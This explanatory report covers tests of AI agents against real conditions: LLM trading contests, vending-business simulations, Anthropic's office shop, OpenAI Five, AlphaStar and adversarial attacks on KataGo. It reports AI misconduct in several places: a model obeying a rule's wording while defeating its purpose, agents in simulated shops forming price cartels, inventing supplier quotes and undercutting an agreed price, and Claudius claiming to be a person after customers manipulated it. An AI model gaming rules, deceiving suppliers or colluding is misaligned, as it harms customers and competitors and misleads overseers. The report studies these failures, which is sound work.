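Small changes to the instructions also altered the results. In early trials, Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in reverse despite notes explaining the order. When the instructions used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, some models became indecisive. Fees from frequent trading also wiped out the models' small gains, so Nof1 rewrote the instructions to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger trades. The contest therefore tested each model together with instructions that Nof1 had revised many times. The same model could behave quite differently with another firm's instructions.

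Some of the models' trading habits were more stable than their profits. Claude rarely bet on falling prices in the first season and still preferred to bet on rises in the second set of contests, while Gemini was willing to bet on falls in both. But Qwen went from 43 trades in the whole first season to 1,418 in one of the later contests, where Grok made 158. Alpha Arena seems to predict parts of a model's trading style better than its profits, much as a backtest predicts a strategy's volatility better than its returns.

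The contest provides little evidence about conduct because the software accepted only a few kinds of order on a short list of assets. But in one of Nof1's trials, a model defeated the purpose of a rule while obeying its wording. Nof1 had forbidden its test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from holding more than three times in a row. The model's reasoning included a complaint about the rule. It then issued a command to set a new trading plan, gave a bland explanation, and went back to holding.

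### Two studies with live prices

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used live prices but imaginary portfolios. Its benchmark, Agent Market Arena, ran four agent designs on each of five language models from August 1 to September 30, 2025. Each agent decided once a day whether to buy, sell or hold shares of Tesla and the drug company BioMarin, as well as bitcoin and Ethereum.

Qian and colleagues' table does not support their conclusion that the agents "consistently outperform" buying and holding. The table has one result for each combination of design, model and asset, and only 23 of the 80 beat buying and holding. Tesla rose 46.9%, while the best agent trading it returned 40.8%. Sixteen of the 23 were on BioMarin, which fell, so an agent could beat buying and holding just by not buying. The formula for daily returns also deducts no trading costs.

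The study's other main finding is that an agent's design affected results more than the choice of language model. That is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from one design, HedgeFundAgent. On each asset, it earned the same return with all five models, including −29.15% on Tesla and 39.66% on Ethereum. The researchers credit its structure, which combines signals from sixteen smaller agents. Returns that agree to the hundredth of a percent suggest instead that the choice of model had no effect on its trades. With another design, TradeAgent, changing the model moved the return on Tesla from −38.7% to 21.9%.

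In *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), a study from the University of Hong Kong's business school, ten models each managed $100,000 for six weeks from April 2026, with the same tools, leverage and live data. They traded mainly currencies, but could also trade precious metals and a US stock index. Returns ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena's first season. Grok made about 200 trades, while DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000. Neither more trading nor more risk reliably produced higher returns.

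Models that had done well on the university's reasoning tests did not necessarily trade well. HKU Business School takes this as a sign that exam-like benchmarks miss something important, and they may. But a ranking based on six weeks of trading would probably differ from any other ranking, including one based on the next six weeks. Qwen's second win is also weak evidence of skill, because the earlier winner would have a one in ten chance of winning again by pure luck, and the version of Qwen had changed between the two wins.

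Flat Circle, a blog about AI and investing, tracked 11 contests of this kind. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model was profitable in only two. Jim Moran, who writes the blog, thinks most of the contests are too short and noisy for firm conclusions. He also points out that the agents lack a hedge fund's research and fast, cheap trading, and would probably do better inside one. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the fund Coatue, adds that anyone whose agent made money would have good reason to keep it secret. Public contests could therefore miss the best trading agents, but this is no reason to trust an agent that has only won a public contest.

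Models may also be good at one part of investing and bad at the whole. In a benchmark from the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often it would have been right by always giving the most common answer. Even a model that can predict earnings well would have to decide when to buy, how much to buy and when to sell.

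### A simulated vending business

Running a small shop is a better test of whether simulated results carry over, because Andon Labs built a simulated version and then helped set up a real one. In the simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' emails, using information about real wholesalers.

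The program simulates customers with a formula. For each product, a language model estimates a normal price, normal daily sales, and how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2, and each 1% rise in price reduces sales by 1.5%. At $2.20, a 10% increase, sales fall by 15%, to 8.5 cans. The program then adjusts that number for the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products in the machine, and adds random variation.

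Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, more than four times its starting money. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and one person who tried the task for five hours reached $844. But Claude increased its net worth in only three of the five runs, and in the worst run it sold nothing. In one failed run it believed too early that its orders had arrived, could not stock the machine, and announced it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI. Such breakdowns tended not to begin when the model's working memory filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubt that memory limits explain them.

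### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a real shop for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop was a small refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers over the company's chat service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

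Claudius lost money, and Anthropic wrote that "we would not hire Claudius". In the simulation, an older model had made a large profit on average. The two tests covered different periods and counted money differently, so the size of the gap means little, but Claudius clearly did worse.

Many of the losses began in conversations with customers. The simulated customers in Vending-Bench could not talk, and could only buy a product at the listed price or not buy it. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others followed, Claudius stocked metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost. Customers also talked it into discount codes and lower prices, and it gave some things away, including a cube. When someone pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its 25% employee discount, it agreed to end the discounts but brought them back within days.

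Claudius also made mistakes that nobody provoked. It told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

One failure did resemble an episode in the simulation. At the end of March, Claudius imagined a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then claimed to be a person and said it would deliver products in a blue blazer. When employees objected, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security staff, much as the simulated shopkeeper had written to the FBI. The Vending-Bench results had therefore suggested that a model might become confused about its situation during a long run, but not that it might be unable to refuse requests for discounts.

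### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a much better business. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model, and the shop expanded to New York and London. It reliably found products, usually charged enough to make a profit, and had few losing weeks.

The newer models were only part of the reason. Claudius could now also see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was a procedure requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them. This made prices higher and waits longer, but also more realistic. Because all these changes overlapped, the results can't show how well the new models would have done with the old tools.

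Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that they ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, which is a reason to doubt that a copy of an agent can supervise it well.

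Claudius improved at ordinary trading with customers who wanted to pay a fair price, but it remained easy to manipulate. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius believed this and ended up announcing that another employee, Mihir, was now the actual chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price. Claudius and Seymour Cash were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until someone told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

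Even the improvement in discounts is hard to interpret, because Anthropic's employees had grown tired of asking for them. Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try both versions of the system in their newsroom, and the reporters also found ways to get things for free. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that an agent with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. A quiet month in the office would have been poor evidence of how the agent would do in the newsroom, where the customers were new and treated it as a puzzle.

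Anthropic attributes many of these failures to training models to be helpful. Claudius made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice, which customers could exploit. Better tools show such an agent what an item cost, but they don't give it a reason to distrust a customer who asks for a discount.

### Price-fixing between simulated shops

Andon Labs' next simulation, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and scores an agent by its final bank balance. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, starting from $500, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500, according to Futurism. In July, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to TechFeed. Anthropic's two shop reports cover only models from 2025, so they don't show whether these higher simulated balances would mean higher profits in an office shop.

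In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Opus 4.6 organized a price cartel there. The magazine Inc. reports that the model also made up much lower quotes from other distributors and cited them to a supplier.

Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deception, but also made less money. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, the next model Andon Labs tested, lied to suppliers, as models before Opus 4.8 had. It was the only one of three models in the Arena to propose fixing prices. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

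In the July 24 round, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed on the same simulated street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they wrote to each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. Each paid $1.50 for a bottled drink. Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then charged $2.14 after the others agreed. This reduced Sol's profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64 and made it the cheapest seller. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

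Price fixing between competitors is illegal in the United States and most other countries, but in this simulation it could only help an agent's score. The same is probably true of many newer tests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulated supermarkets, online stores and export businesses that researchers have built for language models, and notes that such tests score an agent mainly on its economic results. A buyer who picks the agent with the highest balance may therefore pick one that colludes. Andon Labs found the cartels by reading the agents' messages, not from the final balances.

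It is less certain that these models would fix prices in a real business. They had been told to make as much money as possible, the customers they overcharged were simulated by a formula, and a model that recognized the simulation might have treated it as a game. In the office, Claudius did almost the opposite and was too generous to its customers. But Claudius ran on a different model, and it dealt with people who were trying to outwit it rather than programs it could easily exploit. Project Vend also can't show whether an agent would join a cartel in a real business, because Claudius had no competitors to collude with.

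## OpenAI Five and AlphaStar against the public

An agent that beats the opponents its developers chose may do worse when anyone can try to beat it. In 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind tested this with game-playing programs. OpenAI opened its Dota 2 program to anyone with an internet connection, and DeepMind entered its StarCraft II program in the game's public rankings. OpenAI retired its program that April, and DeepMind declared its StarCraft II challenge complete the same year. Neither program was a language model, but the tests are still useful because members of the public played thousands of games against programs that had already beaten professionals.

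### How OpenAI Five learned Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. Games last about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned the game, with five copies of one neural network controlling the five heroes.

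The network began with random behavior and improved by *self-play*, learning from games against itself instead of from people. The latest version played itself in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. OpenAI (2018) explains that the older opponents were meant to keep it from settling on too few strategies. The training software made actions more likely if they had led to rewards. The network earned rewards for winning and for signs of progress such as collecting gold, minus whatever the other team had earned. OpenAI also randomized features such as the heroes' health and speed to expose the network to more varied situations. By April 2019, Five had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years, according to OpenAI (2019).

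OpenAI Five never played the full game. Even in 2019, its matches allowed only 17 of the 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written code, not the network, chose which items to buy and controlled the courier that delivered them. Five also received the game state as about 16,000 numbers, so it saw everything visible to its team at once, while a person has to click around the map. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, a little faster than the typical human time of about 250.

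### From the one-on-one bot to the world champions

OpenAI's first Dota program played one-on-one games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that in August the program beat two top professionals, Arteezy and Sumail, 10–0 and 6–0. Sumail called it unbeatable. OpenAI then set it up at The International, the game's world championship, where visitors played more than 1,000 games against it and tried anything that might work.

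Players found three ways to beat the bot. One was to lure its *creeps*, the computer-controlled soldiers that march toward the enemy base, into a chase around the map. Dozens of creeps followed the player, and the bot eventually lost its tower. Another was to buy two items that made the player faster than the bot at the start. The third was to hit the bot with several early spells in quick succession, which only skilled players could do. When a professional had earlier beaten the bot by buying an unusual item, OpenAI had added that choice of items to the bot's training, and it thought it could fix these three weaknesses the same way. This kind of fix only addresses weaknesses that someone has already found.

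OpenAI Five played its first major public match in August 2018, against a team that included four current or former professionals. OpenAI (2018) reports that Five chose its own heroes for the first two games and won both. For the third, OpenAI let the audience choose Five's heroes, and they deliberately picked a bad combination. Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost. Any team would have struggled with those heroes, so the loss shows how much a result can depend on who chooses the starting conditions and doesn't point to a particular flaw in how Five played.

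Five then lost two games to stronger professionals at that year's championship, where a third party had chosen the heroes. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the company had just removed a rule that gave each hero its own invulnerable courier, but does not attribute the losses to that change. OpenAI kept training the program, using eight times as much computing in total, and on April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

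N0tail, one of OG's players, was confident of winning at least one game in five against OpenAI Five and thought that over 50 games OG would start winning "very very reliably". Irpan, who quoted this in a blog post about the match, expected that a member of the public would soon find a strategy that Five handled badly.

### Four days open to everyone

From April 18 to 21, 2019, anyone could play Five in an event called Arena. Berner and colleagues wanted to learn whether creative or unusual play could beat Five consistently, which a single match against champions could not show. Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, winning 7,215 (99.4%) and losing 42. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that people needed 459 games to get their first win.

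People forfeited 3,140 of the 7,215 games they lost to Five (44%), sometimes right after the teams had chosen heroes and before the main game began. These forfeits made little difference to Five's win rate. Without them, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. Excluding every forfeit is probably too strict, because people often quit when they were already losing.

Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins, and one of those teams won ten. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three other teams each won three in a row, but this cannot be right, because the other 28 teams had only 32 wins between them. Three teams with three wins each would leave 23 wins for the remaining 25 teams, each of which won at least once.

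The team with ten wins won all ten in a row with the same strategy, which ONE Esports describes. Its players spread out along the map's three main routes and avoided group fights with Five's heroes. They killed Five's creeps before they could reach the team's base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attacker has no creeps nearby, so Five could not finish an attack. The players also made themselves invisible, damaged Five's buildings and escaped. Once Five's ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly with items they had bought for attacking buildings, and Five was slow to defend it.

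Self-play probably explains part of this weakness. Berner and colleagues note that Five relied heavily on large group battles. Because it trained against copies of itself, its opponents tended to fight the same way, so it would have had little practice against a team that refused to fight.

### Why the average and the streak are both true

Five's 99.4% win rate is consistent with its ten straight losses because the rate covers all opponents and the losses came against one team. If every game had carried the same 0.58% chance of a loss, a particular team would have had about a 4 in 10²³ chance of winning ten given games in a row. The team with the streak must have had a far better than 0.58% chance in each game. But its ten games were so few of the total that excluding them would raise Five's win rate only from 99.42% to 99.56%.

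Suppose that Five beats ordinary opponents 99.5% of the time but wins only 20% of games against one particular strategy. If opponents use the strategy in a share s of the games, then

overall win rate = (1 − s) × 99.5% + s × 20%

If opponents have a strategy that usually beats Five, its overall win rate depends on how often they use it, even though Five plays equally well in every case. Five wins 99.4% of games if they use the strategy in one game in a thousand, 92% if they use it in one in ten, and 60% if they use it in half.

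The 20% figure is invented, but the team's streak of ten wins in ten games gives a rough idea of the real one. By the formula for clean records, the streak is compatible with a true win rate as low as 74%, which would leave Five winning about a quarter of the games. This estimate of the team's win rate is probably somewhat high, because the streak is the best result among thousands of entrants. But luck alone is a poor explanation, since even a team with a 50% chance in each game would win a given ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries, and hardly any other team won even twice.

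The average is a reasonable guide to how Five will do against the next stranger, but the streak is more relevant to a determined opponent, who can search for a winning strategy and then use it every time. Sharing makes the search easier, and players discussed Five's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord during the event. OpenAI did not train Five on the Arena games, so a strategy that worked on Thursday would still work on Sunday. Players had only four days to search by hand, and researchers have since automated the search by training programs to beat one particular opponent.

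Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was more hopeful. According to GamesBeat, he said that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-programmed bots suffer from, and that this made OpenAI more confident that it could make future AI systems robust "in the wild". Five was much harder to exploit than the one-on-one bot, and the winning strategy took skill and coordination. But at least one team could reliably beat Five, and OpenAI had said before the event that it wanted to learn to what extent people could do this.

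Brockman also acknowledged that the hand-written parts were a weakness that more training would not fix, though Five could still learn to deal with invisibility. OpenAI never tested a retrained version against the public, so nobody knows whether the same team would have found another way to win.

### AlphaStar's anonymous games

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and command them in real time, using one of three factions called races. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its program AlphaStar first to imitate 971,000 recorded human games and then in a league of agents that played each other. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues warn in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that pursuing a high average win rate can produce a player that is easy to exploit. The league therefore included exploiters, agents meant to find weaknesses in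 the others, and the main agents trained most against opponents they struggled to beat.

An early version of AlphaStar won all ten test games against two professionals in December 2018. A month later one of them, MaNa, won a live game against a version with a more restricted view of the map. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* attributes the win to MaNa finding and exploiting an obvious failure in how the program managed its units. Critics objected that AlphaStar had won the earlier games partly through superhuman speed and precision.

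For the public test, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it view the map through a movable camera, as people do. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw. It also decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to a surprise. Dario Wünsch, the other professional from the December games, judged these conditions fair, but he was also on the team and co-wrote the paper.

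AlphaStar played on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service, where a ranking system called the ladder matches players of similar strength. The final version played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 players on the European server. Its 68% win rate isn't comparable with Five's 99.4%, because anyone could play Five in Arena, while the ladder matched AlphaStar mostly with very strong players.

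AlphaStar played only people who had agreed to take part, and they did not know which of their games were against it. *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, the test announcement from the game's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment, explains that they weren't told because DeepMind wanted them to use their usual mix of strategies. During the test of an earlier version, some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In recordings of those games, they saw actions that would be very hard for a person to perform. DeepMind stopped that part of the test and used several accounts for the final version to make it harder to identify.

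Anonymity made the measurement of ordinary playing strength fairer, but it also kept determined opponents from preparing for AlphaStar, seeking a rematch, or telling others what worked, because they didn't know they were playing it. If Five had played under these conditions, the team that won ten straight games would probably have met it once or twice and never learned that the same strategy could keep beating it.

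Ninety games are also too few to reliably reveal a rare weakness. If one opponent in 100 used a strategy that always beat AlphaStar, there would be a 40% chance that nobody used it in 90 games. Vinyals and colleagues state that the test does "not directly measure" how well AlphaStar would resist exploitation by people who played it repeatedly. They used exploiter agents to address this during training, but those were programs from DeepMind's own league, not people. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa said that a professional could still spot some of the final version's weaknesses.

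### Open opponents in a closed game

Playing strength carried over well to games against strangers. Five had learned without any human games and still beat nearly everyone, and AlphaStar was competitive with some of the best players in Europe. This was possible largely because the tests changed only the opponents, whom the organizer of a closed competition would normally choose, and kept the game's rules, actions and stakes. The programs could only make moves, and a player who lost a game lost at most some rating points. Neither test could therefore provide evidence about how the programs would treat people outside the game.

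The developers also had to keep the game close to the one their programs had trained on. OpenAI moved Five to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with OG and continued training it on that version. When Blizzard changed StarCraft II's set of seven maps a few weeks before the ladder test, DeepMind had AlphaStar play only on the four maps it had already trained on instead of retraining it. OpenAI also tried expanding Five's pool to as many as 25 heroes. After several weeks of training, Five played the added heroes at about the level of the top 5% of players, which was not good enough for a match against professionals. Even a modest change within the game could remove much of a program's advantage.

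OpenAI said in 2018 that it would ultimately judge its Dota system by its use in real-world tasks. It used the same training software to teach a program to turn a block with a robotic hand, first in simulation and then with a physical hand. But the program had trained on that task from the start, so its success is evidence that the training method works outside games, not that Five's skill at Dota 2 would transfer to other tasks.

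## KataGo and opponents trained to beat it

The players who beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row found their strategy by hand. A computer can search for such a strategy automatically, over a million games against one opponent. Researchers have done this to KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. The resulting adversarial policy won nearly every game against KataGo, but a novice on the research team could beat the policy.

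### Self-play, search and visits

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. KataGo learned by self-play, as Five did. For any position, its neural network's two main outputs are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*).

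The network alone plays about as well as a weak professional. KataGo becomes much stronger by looking ahead before each move. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. On its own turns in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

average result + c × p × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here p is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of positions searched below the current one, n is the number searched under that move, and c is a constant. The first term favors moves that have turned out well, and the second favors moves that have a high network probability but that the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's point of view. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win, and this estimate updates the averages further up the tree.

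Each such trip down the tree is called a *visit*, so the number of visits measures how much KataGo looks ahead before it moves. In training, the network learns to predict the winner of each game and the moves that the search selects. Improving the network also improves later searches, because they use its predictions.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already better than any person at a little over 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they put its rating at about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top-ranked human. On the usual rating scale, a gap that size means KataGo should win about 98% of games. In their main tests of the attack, they gave KataGo 4,096 visits.

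### Training against a frozen copy

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its internal weights. They froze a copy of KataGo, the victim, so that it could no longer learn. Then they started a much smaller network, the adversary, from random values and had it play the victim repeatedly. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because learning from the victim's turns would have trained it to imitate KataGo.

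The adversary also looked ahead, with 600 visits per move, but its search predicted replies differently. A self-play program predicts its opponent's moves with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary used KataGo's network instead, so it could find moves that work against KataGo even if other players would easily answer them. The predictions were imperfect because they left out KataGo's own search. Simulating that search in full would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

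An untrained adversary would lose almost every game to the strongest KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version from the project's public archive. Each time the adversary won often enough, they switched to a stronger version. After reaching the strongest one, they gradually raised that version's search to 131,072 visits per move.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession, and the first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, while it was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then blocked KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But when they repeated the training against the patched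 KataGo, a second adversary found a completely different trick, which also worked against KataGo without the patch and with far more search.

### The trap on a small board

The second trap, the *cyclic attack*, depends on capturing. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, which the opponent captures by filling every empty point next to it. In this simplified 9×9 position, W marks the victim's white stones and B the attacker's black stones.

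```
. . . . . . . . .
. . B B B B . . .
. B W W W W B . .
. B W B . W B . .
. B W W W W B . .
. . B * B B . . .
. . . W . . . . .
W W W W W W W W W
. W . W . . . . .
```

Ten white stones form a ring around one black stone, and other black stones surround the ring. The ring touches only two empty points, one inside it and one marked with an asterisk. White's stones at the bottom are safe because they enclose several separate empty areas that Black cannot fill at the same time.

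If White plays on the asterisk, the ring joins the safe stones. If White plays elsewhere, Black takes the asterisk. White can then capture the black stone inside the ring, but this leaves the ring with a single empty point. Black plays there and captures all eleven white stones.

A beginner can see this danger by counting empty points, but KataGo's network badly misjudges such rings. In real games the rings are usually larger, and the last chance to save one comes several moves before the capture. That gap averaged about six moves in a sample of games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits, and about eight in games it lost with 10 million. The adversary needs room to build the trap and succeeded only on boards of at least 12×12.

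In one game that Wang and colleagues analyze, the adversary played so badly at first that KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before the tenth move. At move 20 the adversary began a small group that looked lost. KataGo surrounded it with a ring of stones, and from move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a person might find after a few months of play. In such games KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture, so it gives little warning of the loss.

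A later experiment shows that the ring itself can cause a large error in a program's evaluation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built an 11×11 position in which Black was winning and White had a ring. Their own strong Go program, with 512 visits, gave White an average 80% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the program also evaluated the original position correctly.

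### Results against KataGo and other programs

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games (72%) with 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The researchers also took five positions from lost games, each at the last moment when KataGo could have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

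The adversary played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at about the level of a novice. KataGo beats professionals, ordinary amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. A rating places players on a single scale, which can't represent such a loop.

*Exploitability* measures the worst case instead. It is the gap between what an agent would score with perfect play and what it scores against the opponent best suited to beating it. If players take each color equally often, two perfect players would each win half their games. KataGo won 2.7% against the adversary, so its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50, and it may be higher because a better adversary may exist.

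The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on. Without further training, and with its search still predicting KataGo's replies, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), both at superhuman settings. Those win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

A person was better at adapting the method than the adversary was. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest then available on the server, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat almost any opponent. *Human games*, the researchers' collection of game records, also lists six wins in nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.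 Other players have since used the ring against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code and network are private.

Self-play probably explains why so many programs share the weakness. An idealized form of self-play provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program learns only from the positions that arise in its own games. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the later research, KataGo's developer said that rings are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them. Rings also come in a huge number of varieties, depending on their size, what is inside them and which other groups are in danger. The developer expects any one adversary to find one or two weak spots and stop searching for others.

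### Three defenses

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the trap was already under way. Tseng and colleagues tested this defense and two others. They measured computing in GPU-days, with one GPU-day being the work a V100 graphics processor does in a day.

Training KataGo on known positions cut the old adversary's win rate to zero. The researchers then trained that adversary further against the improved KataGo, and its win rate rose to 92%. This extra training used 8% as much computing power as the defense, and the new trap was a slight variation on the old one.

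Researchers also found a "gift" attack that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. An adversary using this attack beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits.

The developer added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 the gift adversary won none of 200 games. Another ring adversary then beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The researchers had trained this adversary, starting from an earlier one, in 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train the network.

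For the second defense, the researchers alternated between improving the defender and improving the adversary for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With enough search, it won more than 95% of games against each adversary it had trained against. But the ninth-round adversary, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games even when the defender used 65,536 visits.

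The researchers trained a new adversary without using any of the intermediate defenders, and it won 81% of games when the defender had 512 visits. Training it took 1,401 GPU-days, just under 5% of the defender's total, but most of that total went into KataGo's original training. The defense, including the adversaries it trained against, took about 6,600 GPU-days, roughly five times as much as the new attack. The new adversary's win rate fell to 4% when the defender had 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds gave some protection, at least against this adversary.

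The third defense changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board and might therefore miss the shape of a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. But the original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without further training, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design was not the cause of the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might do better.

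The table gives the main results from Tseng and colleagues. The computing column includes the computing used to train any earlier adversary the attacker started from.

| Defender | Adversary | Defender's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on known positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
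| Same | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | New adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer in the last row was not fully trained. It had received only 563 GPU-days of training, far less than the adversary carried over from the attack on KataGo.

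Defending against one known attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114. But the defender has to handle every variety of ring, because an attacker needs only one that still works. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest three approaches, which they did not test: finding ways to generate many different attacks with less compute, training against a varied population of opponents (as DeepMind did with AlphaStar), or updating the defender while someone is attacking it.

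### KataGo and related research since 2024

Researchers have kept working on both network design and the search for weaknesses. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network with both convolutional and transformer layers against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe this design as more robust but still vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches for situations an agent handles badly without training an opponent. Such a fast search could help defenders as well as attackers, because the resources needed to train adversaries limited the nine rounds.

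KataGo is still improving. In the release notes for version 1.16.5, its developers link to the latest networks, which anyone can download, and invite volunteers to donate computing time. Tseng and colleagues' figures stop at the network of May 2024, so they don't show how vulnerable current networks are.

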